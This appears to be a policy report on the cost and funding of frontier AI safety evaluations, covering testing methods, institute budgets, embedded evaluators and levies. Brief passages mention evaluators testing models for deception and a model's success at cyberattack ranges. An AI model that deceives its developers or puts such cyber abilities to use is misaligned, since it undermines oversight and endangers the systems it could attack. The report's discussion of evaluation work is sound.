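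Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model completes a cyber range about 10% of the time or about 40%. It can keep a score that starts at 1 and changes after each attempt. A success is four times as likely at the higher rate (0.4/0.1), so each success multiplies the score by 4. A failure is two-thirds as likely (0.6/0.9), so each failure multiplies the score by two-thirds. If the institute accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, it concludes that the rate is 40% when the score reaches 19, or 10% when the score falls to 1/19. The test ends after three attempts if all of them succeed, and after eight if all of them fail.

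This takes about 11 attempts on average if the true rate is 40% and 13 if it is 10%, compared with about 20 for a test with a fixed number of attempts. At an estimated $445 per attempt with Claude Mythos Preview, the cost falls from about $8,900 to between $4,900 and $5,800. The method saves little if the true rate is between 10% and 40%, and it gives a less precise estimate of the rate.

Running attempts one at a time can also take longer, because the institute has to see each result before it decides on the next attempt. Twelve ten-hour attempts in a row take five days, whereas 20 run at the same time take ten hours. Batches of four or five would be a reasonable compromise before a release. The institute also has to set the stopping rule in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good gives misleading results.

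Staged testing gives every task a small budget first, then gives a large budget only to tasks still in doubt. AISI now tests at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. Agents usually stop when they succeed, so the savings come from choosing which failed attempts to continue.

In an invented example, an agent makes five attempts at each of 100 tasks with a cap of 10 million tokens. It succeeds in 300 attempts, which use 4 million tokens each, and 200 attempts fail at the cap. Of the failures, 150 are on 30 tasks that the agent never solved. At $0.85 per million tokens, this first stage costs $2,720. The evaluator now has a choice:

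| Second stage, up to 50 million tokens per attempt | Extra cost, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Continue all 200 failed attempts | $6,800 | $9,520 |
| Continue two attempts at each of the 30 unsolved tasks | $2,040 | $4,760 |

The cheaper choice halves the bill but makes the evaluator more likely to miss an ability. If a continued attempt has a 30% chance of success, two attempts both fail 49% of the time, compared with 17% for five. The cheaper choice also leaves out the tasks that the agent solved only sometimes, so the evaluator can report which tasks the agent has solved at least once but not its average success rate at 50 million tokens. If the software can't resume saved attempts, the 60 attempts have to start again and cost up to $510 more.

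*EarlyEval* (2026) stops an attempt partway and predicts from the steps so far whether it would have succeeded. This could work well when an agent is clearly on the wrong track. It is riskier for frontier tests, because a successful agent may look stuck for a long time before it finds the answer. A predictor trained on short attempts would have few examples of late successes like those AISI found in its cyber suite.

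AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which a larger budget no longer increases the number of tasks a model can solve. Evaluators could safely stop there, although they may have to spend more than the minimum to find it.

### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

Some budgets are larger than any evaluator can afford. Noam Brown, who has worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, argues that safety tests have to take such budgets into account. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the abstract of a conference talk, he proposes plotting performance against the amount of computing used and updating developers' safety frameworks to allow for heavy use.

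According to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a reinforcement learning course, safety evaluations typically have budgets under $100, but a determined state could easily spend $10 million on running a model. Evaluators should therefore project how a model would do with far more computing power. (Liu, in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, names Brown as the guest lecturer on the subject.) The $100 figure is too low for a whole evaluation but fits a single attempt, such as AISI's $85 attempts with Claude Opus 4.6.

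Brown is right that direct testing cannot settle the matter. Suppose the state spends its $10 million on repeated independent attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the state's chance of at least one success is below 5%, an evaluator paying the same prices would have to spend about $584 million, or 58 times as much, without seeing a single success (arithmetic). The evaluator therefore has to extrapolate or leave the question open.

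However, going from $100 to $10 million means extrapolating over a 100,000-fold increase in spending, or nearly 17 doublings. In AISI's example, a model's success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about $43. If the rate kept rising by the same number of points per doubling, it would reach 100% at about $350,000, so that trend can't continue to $10 million. One S-shaped curve through the two points gives a success rate of 99.9% at $10 million, but another that fits them equally well levels off at 40%.

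An agent's gains from extra tokens can shrink as its budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* tracked four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of having the better solution. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the larger set of attempts has ten-to-one odds of containing the best one. All four systems kept improving, but by the largest budgets they were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase. The slowdown came at different budgets on different tests, so an evaluator cannot assume that the budget at which it appears on one test applies to another.

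An attacker who can recognise the best result can avoid that slowdown by starting fresh attempts. A forecast based on one long attempt could therefore be too low for a patient attacker, even if it is accurate for that attempt.

Curves also change between generations of models. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving at larger budgets. An evaluator who assumed that later models would follow the older models' curves would have underestimated them. Feedback also affected the curves. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4 levelled off without feedback but was still improving at the largest budget when the software told it whether its answers were right.

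Even deciding whether a curve has levelled off is hard. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if the gain over the last doubling of the budget is equivalent to less than one percentage point per tenfold increase, or 0.3 points per doubling. With five attempts at each of 100 tasks, 0.3 points is one or two successes out of 500, which could easily be luck.

Small budgets also add noise. *TML-Bench* (2026) tested data-science agents on the same four competitions with time limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes. In 17 of the 40 pairings of model and competition, performance fell at least once as the time limit increased, even though each result was the median of five successful runs. A trend line fitted to such data may have the wrong slope even within the range tested.

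Some abilities don't show up in cheap runs. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so runs at 1, 3 and 10 million would all have shown zero completions, and those results can't be used to predict how many tokens a first success would take. Counting the steps completed in each run would help.

The value of $10 million in tokens also depends on what else the money could buy. METR (2026) sketches curves in which agents' scores level off at lower spending than people's do, which its author thinks is accurate for most tasks today but could change. At $150 an hour, $10 million would pay for about 33 years of one expert's work, so a state might do better to combine a modest token budget with skilled staff.

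AISI says it is still developing methods to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs, and it lists whether this is possible as an open question. Evaluators could test any such method on existing results by withholding the high-budget ones and trying to predict them from the rest. For now, a forecast for a few times the largest tested budget seems defensible if the evaluator gives a wide margin of error, but one for 100,000 times that budget is closer to a hypothetical scenario. Brown's argument still matters for how regulators read a report, because they can't tell from a curve that is still rising at $85 how the model would perform with $10 million.

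### Using other people's runs

The cheapest option is to reuse test runs that someone else has already paid for. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for overlapping tests of the same models. Most of them publish only a final score, so the next group has no test runs to reuse.

The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind that overview, runs a project called Every Eval Ever to make results reusable. The project provides a common format, programs that check whether a file follows it, and converters for the logs of widely used evaluation tools, including AISI's Inspect. Dozens of contributors have added results to its public collection.

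Ndzomga makes a simpler request, that each leaderboard publish one table with a row for every agent and task, giving the result, model, scaffold and date. His study was possible only because the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and TerminalBench publish such details. The methods of Polo and colleagues also depend on shared results, because they need earlier models' answers to each question.

Using every expensive agent run twice saves at most half the money, and keeping only tasks of middling difficulty saves at least as much by the overview's estimate. For agents, these figures don't support the overview's claim that using each run twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking tests combined. But reuse doesn't require dropping any tasks. Someone with the full transcripts can also grade them again under different rules, or search them for cheating, for a small fraction of the cost of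 new attempts.

Shared results can also help predict scores nobody has measured. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents BenchPress, which predicts models' scores on 133 tests from scores on other tests and estimates how reliable each prediction is. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) addresses the harder case where models have answered few of the same questions. But *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) cites research showing that predictions can get worse when a new model differs substantially from earlier ones. Predictions are therefore useful for choosing which tests to run first, but they are weak evidence that a new frontier model lacks a dangerous ability.

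Reuse has other limits for a government institute. A model that hasn't been released has no public logs. A provider may have changed a model since the original run. A mistake in one group's setup will spread to everyone who relies on its results. Cyber transcripts may contain working attacks, and published tasks can end up in the training data of later models, which would force the institute to replace them. An institute can mostly avoid these two risks by keeping the tasks and transcripts private and sharing a table of outcomes, token counts and costs, with code numbers in place of task descriptions.

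## Who pays for the tests

Developers test their own models and probably pay for more testing than everyone else combined. Outside testers rely on taxes, donations, fees from developers and free access to the models, often in combination. When a government institute tests an unreleased model, for example, taxpayers pay the staff and the developer supplies the model.

### What developers pay for and what they give away

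A developer may run the same tests many times while a model is in training. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the example of Pythia, a family of 16 research models. Their makers published 154 versions of each from different stages of training, 2,464 in all, and testing every version could cost more than the training. The proportion is much smaller for frontier models. The overview puts their training costs at $50–100 million, so the previous section's hypothetical $176,650 cyber evaluation would add at most 0.4%. Its most expensive version, with eight configurations of a high-priced model, would add 4–8%. Developers probably pay less than outsiders for the same tokens, because list prices normally include a profit.

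Outside evaluators often need access to a model before it goes on sale. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The tests of GPT-5 covered long autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory work, and attacks on computer systems. According to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), early access to o3 went to the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers), and Pattern Labs, now called Irregular.

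If such access includes free tokens, it is a large subsidy. It would cut the hypothetical evaluation's cost from $176,650 to $86,000, and the cost of the most expensive version from $3.9 million to $261,000. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised OpenAI's rules, OpenAI compensates assessors with either funding or subsidised computing, and never ties payment to the result.

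Credits can still influence which models appear in a comparison. Kapoor and colleagues thank OpenAI and Google for credits to test those companies' models on the Princeton leaderboard. They don't list Anthropic as a donor, and they left its Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web to avoid an expected bill of $20,000. The model's high price is enough to explain the omission, but the team could have included it if they had free credits.

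OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This is the largest published gift of credits, but it isn't for testing models. It is more than three times AISI's planned annual budget, although a credit probably costs a developer less than its face value.

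### What taxpayers provide

AISI belongs to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans, DSIT (2025) set aside £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, enough to maintain its current operations. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, and *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the industry association techUK, lists this among the measures in the final Budget.

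HM Treasury hasn't said how long the extra money has to last. It would raise the annual budget to £90 million if spread over four years, or £120 million if spread over two. Only part of the budget pays for tests, because AISI also advises policymakers, does its own safety research and has awarded more than £15 million in grants.

Britain has also invested in public computing. DSIT reports that Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, launched in July 2025. A machine like this can run open-weight models, but it doesn't lower the cost of testing closed models, because their developers don't release the weights.

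CAISI has much less money. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. A group of House members cites the same amounts in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asks for full funding of NIST's AI work.

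The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Other sources give $10 million instead of $11.0 million, and *NIST Budget Update* doesn't explain the difference. The money would pay for tests related to cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats, and for analysis of the best Chinese models. The same request would cut laboratory funding at NIST, which CAISI is part of, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

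Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by late November 2026. A temporary funding law was due to expire on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

A separate bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. When a House committee considered the bill, he proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need. At a hearing the next month, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the government struggles to recruit expert testers, who could easily earn more in private companies. At $200,000 a year, METR's example of a professional's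 salary, $10 million would pay 50 CAISI staff and leave nothing for tokens, machines or offices.

AISI's £60 million is about $78 million (assuming $1.30 to the pound), which is seven to eight times CAISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six, which fits the same figures without converting pounds to dollars. It also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

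The EU's AI Office buys some of its expertise from contractors. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance to help the office assess risks from general-purpose models, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

### Donors and paying clients

The independent evaluators that frontier developers rely on are mostly non-profits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The Princeton leaderboard, for instance, depends on two philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, and three bodies within the university. METR has said it uses free model access and credits from AI companies but doesn't accept payment from them for its evaluations.

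OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce the original FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only after it had introduced the test, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known OpenAI was paying. Epoch might not have been able to afford the problems without this money, but the access gave OpenAI an advantage over the other developers being tested. A developer that pays for human baselines or a cyber range could gain a similar advantage unless the contract keeps the tasks secret from it.

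In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators, as the companies call them, can follow a model's development and question staff as well as test the finished product. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

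Anthropic will directly fund the work of its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money, and it acknowledges that there is no settled standard for funding.

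METR has six employees embedded at Anthropic, which provides computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. At $200,000 each, their salaries would total $1.2 million a year. If METR is one of the non-profits that cover their own costs, its donors have to pay those salaries.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that they get less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and OpenAI will supply the tools and computing for their tests. At the same rate, their salaries would add $400,000.

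Money spent on embedded evaluators may pay for few capability evaluations. OpenAI's first assessments cover how models behave during training and internal use, and whether its safeguards work. Anthropic's plans for Faculty include model evaluations, but the job of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is only to review one chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report. A developer can therefore spend a lot on outside oversight without paying for any more attempts at long tasks.

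### When the developer is abroad

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. AISI and CAISI published their joint results on July 23, so they had only a week to test the public version. They didn't state in their report who paid for the tokens.

UK AISI / CAISI estimated K3's overall cyber ability using ExploitBench, a test built by Carnegie Mellon University. Agents must turn 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity. But K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

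The institutes also gave K3 ten attempts at The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens each:

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 |

K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, but the one success shows that the model can do it.

The additional cost was probably small. If each attempt at the range cost between the $46 estimated for GLM-5.2 and the $85 AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6, plus $20 for the network, ten attempts would cost $660–1,050. One attempt at each ExploitBench task, at the $10 average from AISI's own short tasks, would add $410. The valuable parts already existed, since AISI had a range, Carnegie Mellon had built a test, and both institutes had trained staff. Taxpayers paid for the staff and probably for the tokens.

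American developers helped UK AISI / CAISI test their closed models with safeguards switched off, which an outsider normally cannot do alone. Moonshot didn't need to provide this help because K3's safeguards didn't prevent the model from attempting the attacks.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an institute can test the model without permission but has to arrange the computing itself. In the earlier hosting example, renting GPUs for a trillion-parameter model cost $6,720 a week, and staff time to set it up cost another $4,000–12,000. Anyone can also modify the weights, and each modified version may need its own tests. Public institutes will probably pay for most of this work, because a foreign developer that gives its model away has little commercial reason to fund it. Joint tests at least keep two governments from paying for the same attempts.

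### What the law says about cost

The EU's AI Act puts the basic cost of testing on developers, who must evaluate any general-purpose model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk. This also applies to foreign developers that offer such a model in the EU. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts if the developer's information is insufficient or if the Office needs to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through an API or other technical means. The article doesn't specify who pays for the tokens or the experts. For high-priced models, the tokens could cost more than the experts.

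The code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act specifies when independent assessments are required, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. A signatory needs outside evaluators before release unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. It must give its evaluation teams enough computing power for long attempts and repeats. After release, it must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model.

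The exception for a failed search could weaken the rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, believes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. If evaluators are scarce, developers can use the exception more often, which gives them less reason to pay for new evaluators to train and grow. But the code requires developers to start searching early and advertise publicly before they can claim the exception.

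Under Illinois's SB 315, annual audits begin in 2028. If these work like financial audits, developers will hire and pay the auditors. An audit of safety procedures could cost far less than a capability evaluation, because the auditor might only check that the company ran its tests as promised. The law could therefore create a market for auditors without funding many new tests.

### Can the institutes afford it?

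*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* claims that university groups, journalists and government institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. AISI says the cost of a single attempt need not become unmanageable, and that the expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats. Both claims can be true, because many cheap attempts can add up to an expensive evaluation.

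The overview's examples support its claim for universities and journalists. It says that one pass over GAIA can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget, and that testing six models three times each on PaperBench would cost more than $150,000. But $150,000 is 1.5% of CAISI's annual budget and 0.2% of AISI's, and the Princeton leaderboard's $40,000 would be an even smaller share.

A government institute has to test many models in more depth. The table uses the cyber evaluation from the previous section and assumes 12 models a year. It converts AISI's £60 million budget at $1.30 to the pound and excludes the additional £120 million.

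| Evaluation | Cost for 12 models | Share of CAISI's $10 million | Share of AISI's $78 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks and cyber range | $0.7 million | 7% | 1% |
| All tasks, including week-long ones | $2.1 million | 21% | 3% |
| All tasks, higher token price | $6.5 million | 65% | 8% |
| All tasks, higher price, eight configurations | $46.6 million | 466% | 60% |
| The same with free tokens | $3.1 million | 31% | 4% |

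AISI can comfortably afford all but the most thorough version, which supports its view. CAISI could pay for the first two, but it would have to give up most of its other work to pay for the third, and it could not afford anything close to the fourth. The table covers only cybersecurity, and both institutes also test for biological and chemical risks. So the overview is wrong about AISI's ordinary tests but could be right about CAISI when models are expensive and tasks are long.

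Free tokens affect what CAISI can afford more than any likely budget increase would. CAISI could run even the most thorough version for less than a third of its current budget if it got free tokens, but otherwise even the $28 million the administration has requested wouldn't be enough. Whether public testing is affordable therefore depends heavily on access that developers can often refuse.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that frontier token bills grow between threefold and 18-fold a year. At threefold growth, running the evaluation in the table's second row on 12 models would cost $10.8 million two years from now. If AISI's budget stays flat, that would be a manageable 14% of it, but it is more than CAISI's entire current budget. At 18-fold growth, neither institute could keep testing in the same way.

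Even CAISI is limited by more than money. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the setting of the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford argued that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents, because there are more sources of variation. With more money, an institute can run more attempts and more realistic tasks, but money alone won't let it predict how a model will behave in a company's real network. The overview's claim that money runs out first is weakest here, because an institute may run out of good tests before it runs out of money. Experts are also scarce, in CAISI's case partly because of low pay.

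### Should developers or the public pay?

The main argument for making developers pay is that they create the risk and profit from the model. They also control much of the cost, because they set the token price, decide how many versions to release, and can supply the model to testers for less than list price. If the public pays list prices, some of the money goes to the company being tested, which earns more from a test if its model is more expensive to run. In the most expensive version of the hypothetical evaluation, the developer would receive $3.6 million for tokens.

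The argument against is that assessors may go easy on a client. Koivula and Tlaie cite the collapse of the energy company Enron in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. They add that research on financial auditing finds that such incentives systematically bias results in management's favour. Assessors of AI models may also be lenient because they own shares in a developer, depend on one company for regular contracts or hope to work there.

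OpenAI's reported rule that payment never depends on the result addresses only part of this objection. An assessor who receives the same fee whatever it finds may still worry about losing the next contract. Anthropic's payments to Faculty raise this concern more than a small grant would, because Accenture also does other business with Anthropic. For an assessor with many clients, a reputation for honesty is plausibly worth more than any single contract, but there are only a few frontier developers.

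Publicly funded testers don't depend on developers for fees, but they still depend on them for access to models. The UK institute, AISI, cannot force a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and CAISI also relies on voluntary cooperation. AISI also receives some industry money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money isn't for testing OpenAI's models, and the project has more than £27 million from various sources. Still, an institute that tests a company's models should keep that testing well apart from the research the company helps fund.

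Governments have interests of their own. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head four days after he started, partly out of hostility to his former employer, Anthropic, and that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The joint report on Kimi K3 still appeared the following month, so any ban was incomplete. Gates and Szakal describe CAISI's planned expansion partly as a way to strengthen America's dominance over foreign competitors. A government with that aim may be more willing to publish a weak result for a Chinese model than an alarming result for an American one.

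Who funds a test may matter less than who chooses the assessor and who decides what it can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publications by embedded evaluators, in part to protect trade secrets. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its negotiations, and OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over whole reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause applies whether the evaluator is funded by donations or fees.

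Anthropic's outside evaluators also have different publication rights. Reuters reports that the company cannot veto METR's findings, although it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question. SecureBio, which has more limited access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators' dependence on access can also affect people inside an AI company. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

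A levy could make developers pay for tests without letting them choose their assessors. The money would go into a common fund, and an independent body would appoint the assessors and pay them regardless of what they found. Koivula and Tlaie describe an older example of pooled inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the safety-inspection organisations known as TÜV. Pooling makes an inspector less dependent on any one company, but the companies together can still dominate the association. An AI fund would therefore need a board that the developers don't control.

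A levy of 1% on the $50–100 million that the overview gives as the cost of training a frontier model would raise a modest $500,000 to $1 million per model. That would cover the $176,650 evaluation several times over, but not the $3.9 million version. If the law also required free tokens, the larger version would cost only $261,000, and the levy would cover it with $239,000–739,000 left for tests in other fields.

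A levy needs a law, and a national law may not reach a developer that publishes its weights abroad. Developers could understate their training costs, and a fixed charge per model would burden small companies more. Countries could require payment before a model can be sold in their market, but that wouldn't stop people from downloading a free one. Testing models like Kimi K3 would still take some public money.

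Requiring developers to give assessors free tokens would be simpler than a levy and would remove the largest cost of the most expensive evaluations. Free tokens are also less likely than a fee to compromise the assessor, provided the law guarantees them and the developer cannot reduce the allowance after a bad result. Salaries need more protection, since they determine whether an assessor can afford to lose a client. It therefore makes sense for the law to require developers to supply the computing, and for taxpayers or a pooled fund to pay the people who design the tests and judge the results.
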